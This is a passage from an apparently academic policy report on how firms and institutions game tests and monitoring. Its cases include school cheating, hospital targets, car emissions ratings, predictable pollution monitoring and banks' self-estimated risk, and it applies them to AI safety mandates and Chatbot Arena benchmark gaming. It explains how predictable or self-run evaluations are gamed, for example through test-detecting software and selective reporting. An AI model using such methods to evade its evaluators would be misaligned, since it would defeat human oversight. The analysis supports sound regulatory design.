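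The records do not include how teachers spent their time, so this conclusion is inferred from the scores. Weak pupils might have gained less from the same extra teaching, perhaps because it was too advanced for them. But the multitask model predicts this pattern if each child's progress is a separate task and the school earns credit only when a child crosses the line. The pattern also fits the theory of cut-off scores, with the extra effort going to particular children within a school. An AI developer that had to pass separate tests for several hazards might likewise work on the tests it was about to fail and ignore those it had no hope of passing.

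### Altered answer sheets

Some school staff raised scores by changing pupils' answers. After the Iowa test, Chicago teachers or administrators collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for signs of cheating in the answers that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave to each question between 1993 and 2000.

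They combined two kinds of evidence. One was a rise in scores that did not last. If a teacher fills in the right answers, the children know no more than before, so their progress the next year should look unusually poor. For each class, Jacob and Levitt calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

The ranks run from 0 for the smallest gain of any class to 1 for the largest. A class that ranks 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. If a class ranks 0.98 under an excellent teacher and then makes average progress the next year, ranking 0.50, it scores only 1.21.

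The other kind of evidence was an odd pattern of answers. Many pupils in a class might give identical answers to several questions in a row, or get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A large rise and fall in scores or an odd pattern of answers can occur by chance, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. But the classes with the most suspicious answers had a large rise and fall in scores much more often than this weak relationship predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated occurred in about 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

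The true figure is probably higher, because the method usually missed moderate cheating when Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering answers themselves. It detected 4 percent of cases when they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, and just under 60 percent when they corrected six answers for half the class. When they simulated a good teacher who achieved an equally large gain, the method wrongly flagged only 2 percent of cases.

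In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method on real classes. They chose more than 100 classrooms, most of them based on that year's results, and the pupils took a second test a few weeks later under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows pupils' gains since spring 2001, in test points. The citywide average gain on the first test was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths.

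| Type of classroom | Reading gain, first test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, first test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (both subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

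On a retest, the classes under most suspicion lost most of their unusual gains, while those with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of theirs. In another group of classes, cheating had concealed poor teaching. Those pupils' first scores looked ordinary, but they had made only about half the usual progress. A regulator that investigated only spectacular results would miss these classes.

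Cheating also increased with the stakes. In classes one standard deviation below the average, the two policies of 1996 raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. The rate did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above the average, where few pupils risked repeating a grade and few schools risked probation. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th national percentiles, just below the norm that decided whether a school went on probation. Some of the cheating was therefore also aimed at pupils near the cut-off.

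This strongly supports Campbell's first law, because cheating increased where more depended on the scores. Opportunity mattered too. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Mixed-grade classes, which used two versions of the test with different answers, were 65 percent less likely to have a cheating teacher. Jacob and Levitt thought ordinary safeguards could prevent much of this cheating at fairly low cost. Chinese AI providers that grade their own models' answers have a similar opportunity to cheat.

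But cheating of this kind explains very little of Chicago's overall improvement. Suppose the two policies together raised the chance of cheating in every class by 1.1 percentage points, and each case added 10.7 points in maths, the amount the most suspicious classes lost on the retest. The city's average would rise by about 0.12 points. The actual maths gain was about 4 points, a quarter of a typical year's progress. Even if Jacob and Levitt missed several times as many cases as they found, most of the gain had other causes.

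### Texas pupils as adults

Schools are supposed to prepare children for adult life, and a test score is at best an early sign of whether they have. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), followed Texas pupils from high school to age 25 to find out whether pressure to raise scores had helped them.

Texas rated its high schools mainly by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in reading, writing and maths. In 1995 a school needed a pass rate of at least 25 percent in every subject to avoid being rated "Low Performing", and the minimum rose by five points a year to 50 percent in 2000. White, Black, Hispanic and poor pupils each had to reach that minimum as a group too, if the group was large enough. Local newspapers published the ratings, and a Low Performing school could face layoffs or closure. Schools with much higher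 pass rates could be rated "Recognized".

Because the minimum kept rising, a school could be safe one year and at risk the next. Deming and colleagues compared pupils who attended the same school in different years, including years when its rating was in doubt. They assigned each pupil to the first high school that pupil attended, even if the pupil later transferred or dropped out, so a school could not improve its result in the study by pushing weak pupils out.

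Pupils at schools in danger of a Low Performing rating did better on the tenth-grade maths exam. They also took more maths courses, including some above the tenth-grade level, and were more likely to graduate from a four-year college. At 25 they earned about 1 percent more. Nearly all of these gains went to pupils who had scored low in eighth grade.

This is some of the best evidence that a target can produce real gains, and it counts against a strict reading of Goodhart's law. The rise in earnings was roughly what earlier studies of test scores and earnings would have predicted from the rise in scores, so the old relationship held even though schools were under pressure to raise scores. The exam was not particularly good by the standards of the multitask model. It tested maths at about an eighth-grade level, and the state published the questions after each exam but hardly changed the content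 from year to year. But pupils who struggled with eighth-grade maths may have needed exactly those skills for more advanced courses.

The results were very different at schools close to a Recognized rating. Pupils' test scores did not improve. Those with low eighth-grade scores took less maths, were less likely to go to college and finish it, and earned less at 25. Deming and colleagues found strong but indirect evidence that this was because schools had placed more of these pupils in special education, so that their scores did not count.

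Arithmetic may help explain why exclusion was more tempting at the higher pass mark. In a school with 100 pupils, teaching one failing pupil enough to pass raises the pass rate by one percentage point. Excluding a failing pupil instead raises the rate from 30 to 30.3 percent if 30 pupils pass, and from 80 to 80.8 percent if 80 pass. Exclusion therefore raises the rate almost as much as teaching does when 80 pupils already pass, but less than a third as much when only 30 do.

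The losses at these schools support Campbell's second law, since the target made the schooling itself worse for some pupils. Test scores alone would not have shown the harm, because the average score did not fall and the effects appeared years later in the lives of pupils whom the schools had stopped counting.

Deming and colleagues compared Texas schools under more and less pressure, so their results leave out any effect the state's system had on all schools equally and cannot show whether the system as a whole did good. The records also omit people who left Texas, so somebody with a job in another state looks the same as somebody with no job. This probably matters less for college attendance among weak pupils, because fewer than 9 percent of Texas's college-bound graduates went to college in other states, and most of those had high scores.

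### Waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005 the British government rated every hospital and ambulance organisation in England from zero to three stars each year, based largely on whether it met a set of targets. The government published the ratings, and managers of organisations with no stars could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the official results with the findings of inspectors, auditors and parliamentary inquiries.

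One target required emergency departments to treat, admit or discharge patients within four hours. In the official results, the share of patients who stayed longer fell from nearly a quarter in 2002 to about one in twenty by the end of 2004. However, in an independent survey, patients reported more long waits than the hospitals did. The gap resembles an inflated test score, although patients may also have misremembered how long they waited.

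Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Normally, the number of responses would fall gradually as response times got longer. But Bevan and Hood showed records in which many ambulances arrived at or just before eight minutes and very few just after. Some of this cluster could be genuine, because crews may have hurried when the limit was close. But inspectors found evidence that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes. The response times alone don't show how much of the cluster came from extra effort near the limit and how much from falsified records.

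The services also decided which emergencies counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls classified this way ranged from under 10 percent in some places to over 50 percent in others, a gap probably too wide to be due to differences between patients. Like the special education placements in Texas, this classification determined which cases the target covered. An AI developer that defines its own capability thresholds has similar power over which models need extra safeguards.

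The clearest and perhaps most serious example of effort substitution comes from an eye clinic. The hospital had a target for new patients' wait for a first appointment, and met it partly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to incident reports, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. In emergency care, some patients waited in ambulances outside the hospital until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Those ambulances could not answer other calls in the meantime.

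Steven Kelman and John Friedman reached a much more favourable conclusion about the four-hour target in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009). They examined data from all 155 of England's hospital trusts, the organisations that run its public hospitals, for signs of effort substitution and gaming, meaning making performance look better than it was. Waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and the study found no evidence of any of the harms that critics had predicted.

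Both studies could be right. Bevan and Hood gathered evidence that gaming happened, often at particular hospitals, while Kelman and Friedman looked for effects large or common enough to appear in national statistics. If 10 of the 155 trusts had each caused 10 percent more of some harm, the average across all trusts would have risen by only about 0.6 percent, which is easy to miss. The statistics would also leave out any harm that hospitals did not record. Still, a collection of bad cases cannot show that the four-hour target did widespread damage, and the national data make it less likely that it did.

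The multitask model suggests why the four-hour target might have done less harm than the eye clinic's target. To get emergency patients through in four hours, a hospital needs quick test results and free beds, which also help its other patients. Emergency care and other care may therefore be complements. First and follow-up appointments at an eye clinic are much closer to substitutes, because they compete for the same doctors' time.

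## Records of regulated firms: vehicle emissions, air pollution and bank risk

Car makers and banks resemble AI developers more closely than schools do. They seek profits, know their products better than any regulator does, and have legal duties that depend on test results. American air pollution rules work partly through local governments, but the duties they impose also depend on measurements that everyone can anticipate. In all three fields, researchers have compared the official figures with another record, using fuel purchases for cars, satellite measurements for air pollution, and loan defaults for banks.

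### Fuel ratings in the laboratory and on the road

Before 2007, no binding European rule limited how much fuel a car could use. That year the EU announced a limit on carbon emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, averaged across the new cars each manufacturer sells. No manufacturer met the limit at the time. The EU passed the law in 2009 and phased in the limit between 2012 and 2015. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that companies would have paid an average fine of 1,250 euros per car if they had left their fleets unchanged. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also began to tax cars by their official emissions between 2008 and 2010.

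The official figures came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver took the car through two fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a kind of treadmill, one imitating city driving and the other highway driving, while equipment captured the exhaust. Outside laboratories ran the test, but the car makers paid them. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, and car makers removed side mirrors and optional equipment, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to do well at the exact speeds in the cycle.

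Reynaert and Sallee compared the ratings with the records of a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers entered their odometer reading each time they filled up, so the researchers could divide the fuel bought by the distance since the last visit. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. They calculated

gap = (fuel use on the road − official rating) / official rating

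A car with a rating of 4 litres per 100 kilometres that really uses 6 has a gap of 50 percent.

The average gap between official and real fuel use was between 12 and 20 percent for cars released between 1998 and 2006, then grew to almost 55 percent for cars released in 2014. The average official rating fell from 6.2 litres for 2006 cars to less than 4 for 2014 cars, but real fuel use fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 cars to 5.9 for 2014 cars. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. The rest was real, so the policy may have done some good even though the rating had become much less reliable.

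Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which may have made them drive less economically than others. This could affect the size of the gap in any one year, but it would explain the increase only if their driving had changed. The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the car model, the month of driving and the distance each person drove. Depending on the method, the gap for 2014 cars was 34 to 46 percentage points larger than for the oldest ones. If people drove less carefully when fuel cost them less, the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which are more efficient, but it did not.

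The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group, since the policy applied to every manufacturer at about the same time. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence of gaming suggestive, but they could not think of a plausible alternative explanation.

The timing supports Goodhart's law and Campbell's claim that a measure becomes more corrupted the more it is used. Car makers had put the same ratings on labels and in advertisements for about a decade, so they already had a commercial reason to want good ones. The gap grew sharply only after fines and taxes also depended on the ratings.

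The gap grew for every large manufacturer, and the differences between car models did not increase. This fits the design of the rule, which required each company to meet an average across its sales. A lower rating therefore helped on any popular model, not only on those just short of a pass mark.

### How buyers can gain from a false rating

False ratings mislead buyers, but Reynaert and Sallee argue that they may still be better off. A strict standard makes cars more expensive to produce, and a manufacturer that avoids part of that cost by gaming the test may pass some of the saving on to its customers.

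Suppose a law requires a car to use 2 litres less fuel per 100 kilometres. Building such a car would cost 9,000 euros more and save its owner 6,000 euros in fuel. The manufacturer games the test instead, and buyers believe the rating.

| Share of the saving that the manufacturer passes on | Reduction in price | Fuel saving the buyer loses | Net effect on the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | €9,000 | €6,000 | Gains €3,000 |
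| Two-thirds | €6,000 | €6,000 | None |
| Half | €4,500 | €6,000 | Loses €1,500 |

False ratings also lead some people to buy cars they would have rejected had they known the real fuel use. In simulations of the European car market, Reynaert and Sallee found that this loss was usually much smaller than the benefit from lower prices. The result depends on the assumption that buyers value fuel savings correctly. If they care too little about future fuel costs, they benefit from a standard that forces them to buy efficient cars, and gaming removes that benefit.

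The calculation also leaves out climate damage. Reynaert and Sallee value the carbon reductions that did not happen at 1.2 billion dollars a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014, assuming damage of 40 dollars per ton. If the standard is set at the right level, gaming makes society worse off even when buyers gain.

AI customers could be in a similar position. A developer that games an expensive safety test may sell its model sooner or more cheaply, while people other than its customers bear most of the risk of a serious accident. Customers would then have little reason to expose the gaming, and some might prefer not to know.

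Without a standard, buyers who believe a false rating lose money, because the manufacturer can charge more for a car that seems efficient. They also lose money if the government taxes fuel instead of regulating ratings. Drivers pay the tax on every litre their cars burn, so an inflated laboratory result doesn't reduce it. For AI, the closest equivalent to a fuel tax is liability, but it works only if courts can trace the harm to a model and the company can afford to pay.

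### Volkswagen and the move to road tests

Carmakers raised fuel ratings mostly by exploiting loose rules, but Volkswagen broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of equipping diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay 4.3 billion dollars in penalties, in addition to the cost of buying back or repairing cars.

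Reynaert and Sallee doubt that regulators would have removed the cars from the market so quickly if most new vehicles had had the same fault. They suspect that manufacturers felt safe gaming the fuel test partly because their competitors were doing it too. This is a particular problem for AI regulators because only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and a government might hesitate to ban all of those models at once.

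Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads. Manufacturers know the general conditions of the test but not the exact traffic, weather and speeds, so it is harder to design a car for the test alone. The road test has limits for nitrogen oxides and the number of particles. The official fuel rating still comes from a laboratory test, although the EU adopted a more realistic driving cycle for it in 2017. Since 2021, new petrol and diesel cars have also had to record their fuel use, so officials can now compare the official ratings with fuel use on the road, as Reynaert and Sallee did with data from fuel cards.

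### Air pollution on days without monitoring

The US Clean Air Act limits the concentration of fine particles in outdoor air. The EPA uses readings from monitoring sites to decide whether each county complies. In counties that do not comply, factories face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and the local government can lose federal approval for highway projects. Both companies and officials therefore want to avoid readings above the limit.

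Many air-monitoring sites collect particles on a filter that staff must fetch and analyse. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about 41,000 dollars a year with daily monitoring and 21,000 dollars with monitoring every sixth day. The EPA allows many sites to use the six-day schedule and publishes the monitoring dates before the year begins.

Satellites can measure air pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used images from a NASA satellite that passes over the United States at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block in each 10-by-10-kilometre square. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Because monitoring happens every sixth day, the monitored day moves through the week, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain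 the results.

Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such pattern around sites that measured every day, and the difference disappeared when the EPA retired a site, even though the calendar still applied elsewhere. This is strong evidence that the monitoring schedule caused the difference. After a site closed, pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others, so people seem to have been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to the rest of the week.

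The response was much stronger than average in counties at risk of exceeding the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Pollution was more than 7 percent higher on unmonitored days if the previous month's readings had exceeded that limit, but no different if they had been far below it. If a county averaged 14.5 micrograms on monitored days and 7 percent more on other days, its true average would be about 15.3, which is over the limit even though its recorded average complies.

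A single factory probably could not have produced this pattern, because factories usually can't see last month's readings and one factory has little influence on a county's average. Zou also looked at local governments, which can respond to forecasts of bad air by issuing warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. But the increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't explain much of the overall difference. Large differences were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which often run well below capacity and can presumably shift production between days more easily than a power plant can. This suggests that officials and factories may have coordinated, but Zou did not observe any coordination.

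Random dates would make this kind of gaming harder, but they would complicate collecting and analysing filters, and local officials might still find out the dates. More frequent monitoring may be enough. At sites that measured every third day, the difference was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance.

Officials who run their own monitors can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to stop working when local governments had issued pollution alerts, and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. One remedy is to treat a missing result as a bad one. Zou explained on the podcast Resources Radio that the US Acid Rain Program can replace missing data with the highest recent reading, and that companies in the programme rarely leave gaps. An AI regulator could similarly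 assume that a model has a dangerous capability if its developer skips the test for it.

The timing of many AI mandates is even more predictable than the six-day calendar. SB 53, for example, requires a transparency report when a model is released, and the developer chooses the release date. Unannounced later tests would make it riskier for a developer to relax its safeguards after release.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

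Bank regulation is the closest parallel to a developer that tests its own model. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is money from the bank's owners that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Capital is expensive, so banks generally prefer to hold less of it.

Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, a bank's capital requirement depended on broad categories of loans and other assets. A bank needed 8 euros of capital for an unsecured company loan of 100 euros, whether the company was healthy or close to failure. Banks therefore had a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest on loans that required no extra capital.

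Its successor, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007 and was meant to correct this. It let banks use their own statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement. A bank needed about 5.19 euros of capital per 100 euros lent if the estimated probability was 0.38 percent, a typical figure, and about 6.09 euros if it was 0.54 percent. Banks could also keep the standard rule, which remained close to the old one.

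Supervisors had to approve each model. The bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and had to check its accuracy every year afterwards. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied for model-based regulation, but they were the largest and accounted for about half of the loans.

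These 45 banks moved their loans to the new system in stages over several years. Meanwhile, they also estimated default probabilities for the loans still under the standard rule, where the estimates had no effect on capital. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare the same banks' estimates with and without a legal consequence, and check their accuracy against defaults over the following year.

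| Year | Model-based loans: predicted defaults | Model-based loans: actual defaults | Standard-rule loans: predicted defaults | Standard-rule loans: actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

The default estimates that determined how much capital the banks had to hold were too low every year, while the banks' other default estimates were slightly too high. Surprise at the financial crisis might explain low estimates in 2008, but not why only one set was too low, or why that set was still too low in 2012.

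But the two sets of loans went to different companies, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, one under each system. The banks' estimates of the probability that the same company would default were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected capital.

The banks charged an average of 8.8 percent interest on the model-based loans and 7.9 percent on the others, which suggests that they knew the model-based loans were riskier than their reports implied. This evidence covers only a small share of the loans, and the researchers calculated the rates from other data because banks did not report them.

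Banks also underreported risk most where doing so saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low estimate saves a lot of capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, but 0.53 percent did. Part of this ninefold difference would appear even if banks estimated honestly, because choosing loans for their low estimates picks out many estimates that are too low by chance. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year, and this selection problem does not affect that finding.

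If the banks had used actual default rates, the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans would have been 34.7 billion euros higher, an increase of 76 percent. About 24 billion of this comes from the quarter with the lowest estimates, so chance errors may account for some of it.

### How the estimates became too low

When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated default risk did not change significantly, so the banks apparently did not rewrite their models to get lower numbers. But by 2010, they had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans they made in the year after the reform than on loans from the year before.

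A bank's risk model uses company accounts, but it can also include judgements about, for example, the quality of a firm's management. A loan officer with doubts about a manager can record them or leave them out. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record bad news once doing so raised their capital requirements. In the multitask model, gathering unfavourable information is a task that supervisors can hardly observe. An AI developer's staff face a similar choice when the official test does not cover something worrying they have noticed about an AI model.

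Honest errors could explain part of the underestimation. Suppose five banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 percent, and the true figure is 0.5 percent. The bank with the lowest estimate can offer the cheapest loan and will probably win the business, so the official records will contain only the estimate of 0.3 percent. The interest rates suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because a bank that believed its low estimate would have no obvious reason to charge more interest.

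Rigid rules may also have prevented banks from correcting their models, but giving banks more discretion would probably not have solved the problem. Banks that could estimate both the likelihood of a default and the resulting loss tended to have lower capital requirements and higher losses than banks with less freedom.

Supervisors may have missed the underreporting because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. Behn and colleagues, by contrast, analysed nearly 238,000 model-based loans together. They could not rule out that banks had too much influence over their supervisors, but they did not accuse the banks of fraud.

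The later Basel III rules set a minimum for the estimated probability of default and limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. The equivalent in AI regulation would be to require basic safeguards for every advanced model, however reassuring its developer's tests are. This would limit what a developer could gain from a low risk score. It would also give developers of truly safe models less credit for being safe, which is the kind of fault that Basel II was meant to correct in bank rules.

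The German banks reported to supervisors who had approved their methods and could check those methods against defaults every year. A developer under SB 53 has more freedom than the banks had, because it tests its model against its own threshold and nobody has to approve the test beforehand.

### Who runs the test, when, and with what consequence

The table compares these test regimes with two of the AI mandates.

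| Test | Who runs it | What the tested party knows in advance | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fuel ratings, old driving cycle | Laboratories paid by the car maker | The exact speeds and accelerations | Fines and car taxes |
| US particle monitoring | Mostly state and local agencies | The dates, up to a year ahead | Stricter rules for factories, possible loss of highway projects |
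| German banks' default estimates | The bank, with a model its supervisor has approved | The formula that converts estimates into capital | How much capital the bank needs |
| China's assessment of AI services | The provider or an agency it hires | The listed risks and, if it tests in-house, the questions | Whether the filing shows compliance |
| Capability thresholds under SB 53 | The developer | The threshold and the test, since it chooses both | Whether it must apply the safeguards it promised |

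Comparisons within each of the three historical cases are more useful than ranking them by the size of the distortion, which would be misleading because gaps in fuel use and in default estimates are different quantities. US counties all faced the same law, but the difference in pollution appeared at sites that measured every six days and not at those that measured daily. This is good evidence that predictable gaps in monitoring encourage gaming. The German banks' estimates were accurate or cautious until they affected the banks' capital, which suggests that the legal consequence caused the change. The European fuel test supports the same explanation, because it kept the same format and kind of laboratories after the law attached greater consequences to its results.

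Neither these studies nor the Gujarat audit experiment isolates the effect of who runs the test. The banks' accurate estimates for standard-rule loans show that a company can assess itself honestly when nothing depends on the answer. A regulator that has to rely on developers' own tests might therefore learn more from results that developers produced for internal decisions before a legal duty depended on those results.

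Unpredictability also has drawbacks. Theory about bank stress tests suggests that secrecy can make firms too cautious, and surprise inspections take up unplanned staff time. An AI regulator could reduce the demand on staff by testing the public version of a model through an ordinary customer account. This would show whether the released product refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model could do without its safeguards.

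### Where AI differs

Researchers could detect these distortions because people agree on the outcomes the tests were supposed to predict, such as how much fuel a car burns or whether a borrower defaults. Many of the dangers that AI tests address have no comparable outcome. If nobody has used a model to build a weapon, it may be because the model cannot help, its safeguards work, or nobody has seriously tried, and experts looking at the same record could disagree about which explanation is right.

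Even an agreed outcome is of little use for checking predictions if it is rare. The German banks predicted that 1.8 percent of their model-based loans would default over the whole period, and 2.6 percent did. In a sample of 100 loans, that would be about two predicted defaults and three actual ones, a difference too small to show whether the estimates were biased. There are far fewer advanced AI models than bank loans, and the worst disasters should be much rarer than defaults.

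AI products also change much faster than cars. A car model keeps the same engine for several years, and its real fuel use stays roughly constant, so Reynaert and Sallee could compare cars of different ages on the same roads. A developer can change a chatbot's training, instructions or tools within weeks, so an accurate test result may no longer describe the product people use, even if the developer has not tried to game the test.

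European officials used one driving cycle throughout the period that Reynaert and Sallee studied, which made the growing gap easy to see. When AI evaluators replace a test because it has become too easy for models, they can no longer compare new results with old ones unless they run both tests on the same models for a while.

Good evidence can also arrive too late to be useful. Zou's data on air pollution end in 2013, and the study appeared in 2021. Behn and colleagues needed several years of defaults to show that the banks' estimates were consistently too low. By the time researchers had comparable evidence about an AI model, its developer would probably have replaced it several times. Regulators would have to start collecting the comparison data by the day a mandate takes effect, and preferably earlier.

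## Records of AI developers under benchmarks and safety tests

Researchers know much more about how AI developers respond to commercial benchmarks than about how they respond to legal mandates. Benchmark scores are public, and developers have competed on them for years, whereas most mandates are new. The benchmarks in these studies have no legal consequences, but a high score attracts customers and press attention, so developers want to do well, as they would under a pass mark. The studies are a poorer guide to triggers, where a developer would prefer a low score.

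### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π(i) and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j))

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss and a 17-point lead means winning about 52 percent of the time.

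*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these match-ups and 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March of that year. No academic laboratory tested a private model in those months.

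To measure the benefit of publishing only the better of two results, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that picks the best of several noisy scores benefits from this noise. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is close to what the reported margins imply, the best of two identical copies would on average score about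 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

The error shrinks as votes accumulate. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the same calculation with a standard deviation of 5 points. It adds that the gain disappears as new users vote on the published model. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a model's score by 11 points and the next 30,000 are unbiased, the combined score is about 1 point too high. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but as LMArena says, their result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary.

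When a developer chooses among versions that really differ, the advantage it gains does not fade as more votes come in. LMArena considers this a good thing, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it does so only if voters prefer the answers that are best for the model's users. The version voters like most may be one that flatters them or writes longer answers, and more votes would not reveal this.

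LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that the organisers' first replies skipped the most important point, which is that companies have a strong incentive to game the ranking if they can quietly withdraw their weaker results.

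Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. But both sides agree that private testing happened and that selection can raise a score. This supports Campbell's first law, in that companies chose among results on an indicator that mattered to them. It doesn't show effort substitution, because nobody measured what the companies neglected, or that private testing increased as the ranking became more important, which is the core of Campbell's claim.

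Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena instead planned to mark its published model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues' remedy would also suit a testing mandate, since a regulator could require developers to report every run of an official test.

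### Training on the Arena's questions

A company that supplies its model to the Arena through its own servers also sees every question users ask that model. In January 2025, 7.3 percent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data.

To find out how useful such data could be, they trained three copies of a small model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but with a different share of data from the Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On ArenaHard, another AI model compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

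| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge, which fits Baker's idea of distortion. The result is only weak evidence of effort substitution. The total amount of training was fixed, so Arena data had to displace other data, yet the copy with the most Arena data lost less on MMLU than the copy with 30 percent. MMLU may also be the wrong test for detecting a benefit, because a model probably acquires most of its factual knowledge before this stage of training.

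LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions graded by an AI judge, so the result does not show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that rankings on the two are very highly correlated. But that correlation comes from models not trained in this way, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that it would hold after such training. The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data, but it is not evidence that any developer did so.

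An evaluator can also distort a ranking when no developer is trying to raise a score. LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, often without announcing it, while the mix of questions kept changing. The share of questions in Russian rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, gradually moving the questions from one kind to the other. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed, because the withdrawn model's old results no longer predicted how it would do on the new questions.

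### Practice for the kind of question

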